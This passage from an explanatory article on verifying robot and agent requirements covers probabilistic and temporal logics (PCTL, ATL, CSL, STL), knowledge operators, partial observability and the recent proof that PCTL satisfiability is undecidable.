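Gerlach and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only comparisons between probabilities, or weighted sums of them, that a checker can compute separately once the policy is fixed. Suppose a robot has to choose fairly between two customers, but its random bits are 0 with a probability that drifts between 0.59 and 0.61. John von Neumann's trick is to draw two bits, use the first if they differ, and otherwise draw again. To check whether this is fair, the checker gives a reward of 1 for the result 01 and −1 for 10, then computes the lowest and highest expected reward over all ways the bias can drift. The gap between the two customers' chances can reach about 0.04, so the trick is fair to within 0.1 but not exactly fair.

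Many comparisons of this kind take polynomial time, and in general the time is exponential only in the number of different target sets. Gerlach and colleagues built a prototype on Storm that was orders of magnitude faster than solvers for the general logics on the benchmarks both could handle.

### Knowledge, control and partial observation

A requirement can also depend on what an agent can know. For "the robot never sets out unless it knows that the road is clear", the engineer can use CTL with a knowledge operator, K, and write AG(go → K_robot clear). K_robot clear is true in a state if the road is clear in every reachable state that looks the same to the robot. If a grey car at dusk produces the same camera image as an empty road, the robot does not know that the road is clear in either case and must not set out. AG(go → believes_clear) would let it set out whenever its software had recorded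 that the road was clear, even if the record was wrong.

The model checker MCMAS supports knowledge operators. The modeller must specify which states look alike to each agent. If knowledge depends only on the current observation, the check takes little more computation than an ordinary CTL check. It takes much more if agents remember all their past observations.

For a robot with a stop button, the CTL formula AG EF stopped requires only that a stop remain possible, perhaps with the robot's cooperation. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997, replaces A and E with a quantifier that names a group of agents. AG⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped means that in every reachable state the operator has a strategy that guarantees a stop, whatever the robot does. The model must specify which agents' choices determine each step. If every agent can see the whole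 state, checking this formula takes time linear in the size of the model.

Probabilistic versions of ATL specify properties of stochastic games. In the model with an attentive or distracted driver, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩P≥0.94[F arrived] means that the robot has a policy with which it arrives with probability at least 0.94, however the driver behaves. The formula holds because the robot can guarantee a probability of 0.949. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, can check such formulas. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for solving stochastic games, although iterative methods often work well in practice.

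These policies can depend on the whole state, but a real robot has to act on what its sensors report. Suppose a van blocks the camera's view, and a car is coming half the time. A robot whose policy uses the car's position can always cross safely by waiting for the car to pass, but if the robot has only the camera, it cannot tell when to go. A partially observable MDP adds observations to the model and lets the policy use only those observations. For these models, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability when there is no time limit. Tools therefore compute approximations or search for policies with limited memory.

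An engineer who only wants to verify a bound for every policy can often avoid this difficulty by checking the ordinary MDP. Policies limited to sensor observations are a subset of all policies, so if P≤0.01[F collision] holds on the MDP, it holds for them too.

### Continuous time and signals

CTL and PCTL count steps, whereas a real deadline may be 200 milliseconds or four hours. Continuous stochastic logic (CSL) puts time bounds on continuous-time Markov chains, in which steps occur at given rates. If a fault shuts a robot down at a rate of 0.01 per hour, the probability of a shutdown within four hours is 1 − e^(−0.04), or about 3.9%. PRISM supports CSL, but in a continuous-time Markov chain the time until the next step does not depend on how long the robot has already waited, which is a poor assumption for parts that wear out.

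Engineers can use signal temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or speed. The formula G[0,60](distance > 0.5) requires a robot to stay more than half a metre from people for a minute. A tool can report the margin as well as the verdict, so a robot whose smallest distance was 0.7 metres passed by 0.2 metres. Most tools evaluate such formulas on recorded or simulated runs. Proving them for all runs is much harder, because even reachability is undecidable for general systems that mix discrete steps with continuous motion.

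### Whether any model can meet the requirements

A set of requirements can contradict itself before anyone has built a model. Allegrini and colleagues' list includes the two sub-task properties AG(dispatching → AF in_progress) and AG(canceled → AG canceled). If a sub-task has only one status at a time, these cannot both hold once we add the requirement that a user can cancel during dispatching, EF(dispatching ∧ EX canceled). Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a formula has any model. In *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL*, Křetínský and Rotar (2018) suggest using it to check that specifications are consistent.

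CTL satisfiability is decidable in exponential time. Every satisfiable formula has a model at most exponential in the formula's length, so a search can stop at that size. A positive answer can still be useless if the model it rests on is trivial. For example, without the formula about canceling, the two sub-task properties hold in a single-state model with no sub-tasks. It helps to include formulas such as EF in_progress, which require the system to do something.

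PCTL has no such limit on the size of models, and some formulas have only infinite ones. An example is

P>0[G(¬stopped ∧ P>0[F stopped])]

This formula describes a robot that has a positive probability of never stopping, although stopping always remains possible. No finite chain can satisfy it. The formula is true on an infinite chain where the probability of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, because the robot then has a probability of about 0.58 of never stopping.

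This leaves two questions about a PCTL formula: whether it has a finite model, and whether it has any model. A program can search for a finite model by trying one state, then two, then three, because it is decidable whether a model of a given size exists. If the formula has no finite model, the search never ends. For about 30 years, nobody knew whether there was a method that always finished with an answer. Chodil and Kučera (2024), in *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, showed that there is no such method for finite models. That preprint also claims the result for models of any size, but Chodil and Kučera (2025), *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, credits it only with the finite case. The 2025 paper proves that the general problem is highly undecidable, even for formulas whose only temporal operators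 are F and G.

### How the proof works

Like the proof for policy search, the 2025 proof uses counter machines, in this case a variant of Minsky's. For each machine, Chodil and Kučera construct a PCTL formula that has a model exactly when the machine has a run that executes certain instructions infinitely often. An algorithm for PCTL satisfiability could therefore decide whether a machine has such a run, a problem known to be highly undecidable.

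The difficulty is to store a counter, which can grow without limit, in a Markov chain described by a fixed formula. Chodil and Kučera encode its value as a pair of probabilities, each the probability of satisfying a certain path formula from the current state. If the pair for n is (x, y), the pair for n + 1 is

(λ/(1 − x), λy/(1 − x)),

where λ is a constant. With λ = 14/225 and (1/12, 1/15) for zero, the first few values are:

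| Counter | First probability | Second probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0667 |
| 1 | 0.0679 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.0668 | 0.0003 |

The formula must force the next state to contain the right pair, but PCTL constrains only averages over next states. An average of 0.3, for example, can come from one next state with the value 0.3 or from two equally likely ones with the values 0.2 and 0.4. A model could therefore meet the constraint with a mixture of wrong counter values instead of the correct one.

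This cannot happen because the pairs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, plotted as points in a plane, are corners of a convex shape, and other parts of the formula keep all the relevant pairs inside it. A corner is never an average of other points in the shape, so every next state must contain the correct pair. A single probability would not be enough, because its values lie on a line segment, whose only corners are its two endpoints, and the counter has infinitely many values.

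### What remains possible

The result means that no program can always determine whether a set of PCTL requirements is consistent. The term "highly undecidable" also means that no program can confirm all the consistent sets, or all the inconsistent ones, even if it may run forever on the rest. PCTL therefore has no sound and complete proof system, which would be a set of rules that proves every formula true in all Markov chains and no other formulas. If one existed, a program could list all its proofs and eventually confirm every such formula.

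The result does not affect the check of a given finite chain, which still takes polynomial time. It also leaves several kinds of formula decidable:

| Formulas | What is known |
|---|---|
| only the thresholds 0 and 1 | EXPTIME-complete, for finite models and for all models |
| truth depends on a bounded number of steps | decidable |
| one outer G, with only F and G inside | finite satisfiability decidable; if a finite model exists, one exists with no more states than the length of the formula |

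The second row covers many practical requirements, such as P≥0.99[¬collision U≤10 arrived]. Changing thresholds to 0 or 1 to reach the first row can make a consistent specification inconsistent. For example, P≥0.5[G ¬stopped] ∧ P≥0.5[F stopped] is consistent, because the robot can stop on exactly half its runs. Changing the first threshold to 1 gives P≥1[G ¬stopped] ∧ P≥0.5[F stopped], which is inconsistent because the first part requires the probability of stopping to be 0.

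For requirements outside these groups, an engineer can still search for a small model that satisfies them all. Finding one proves that the requirements are consistent, but if no model with up to, say, 20 states satisfies them, a larger one still might. Often the search is unnecessary because the engineer already has a model of the agent, and the requirements are consistent if that model satisfies every one of them.
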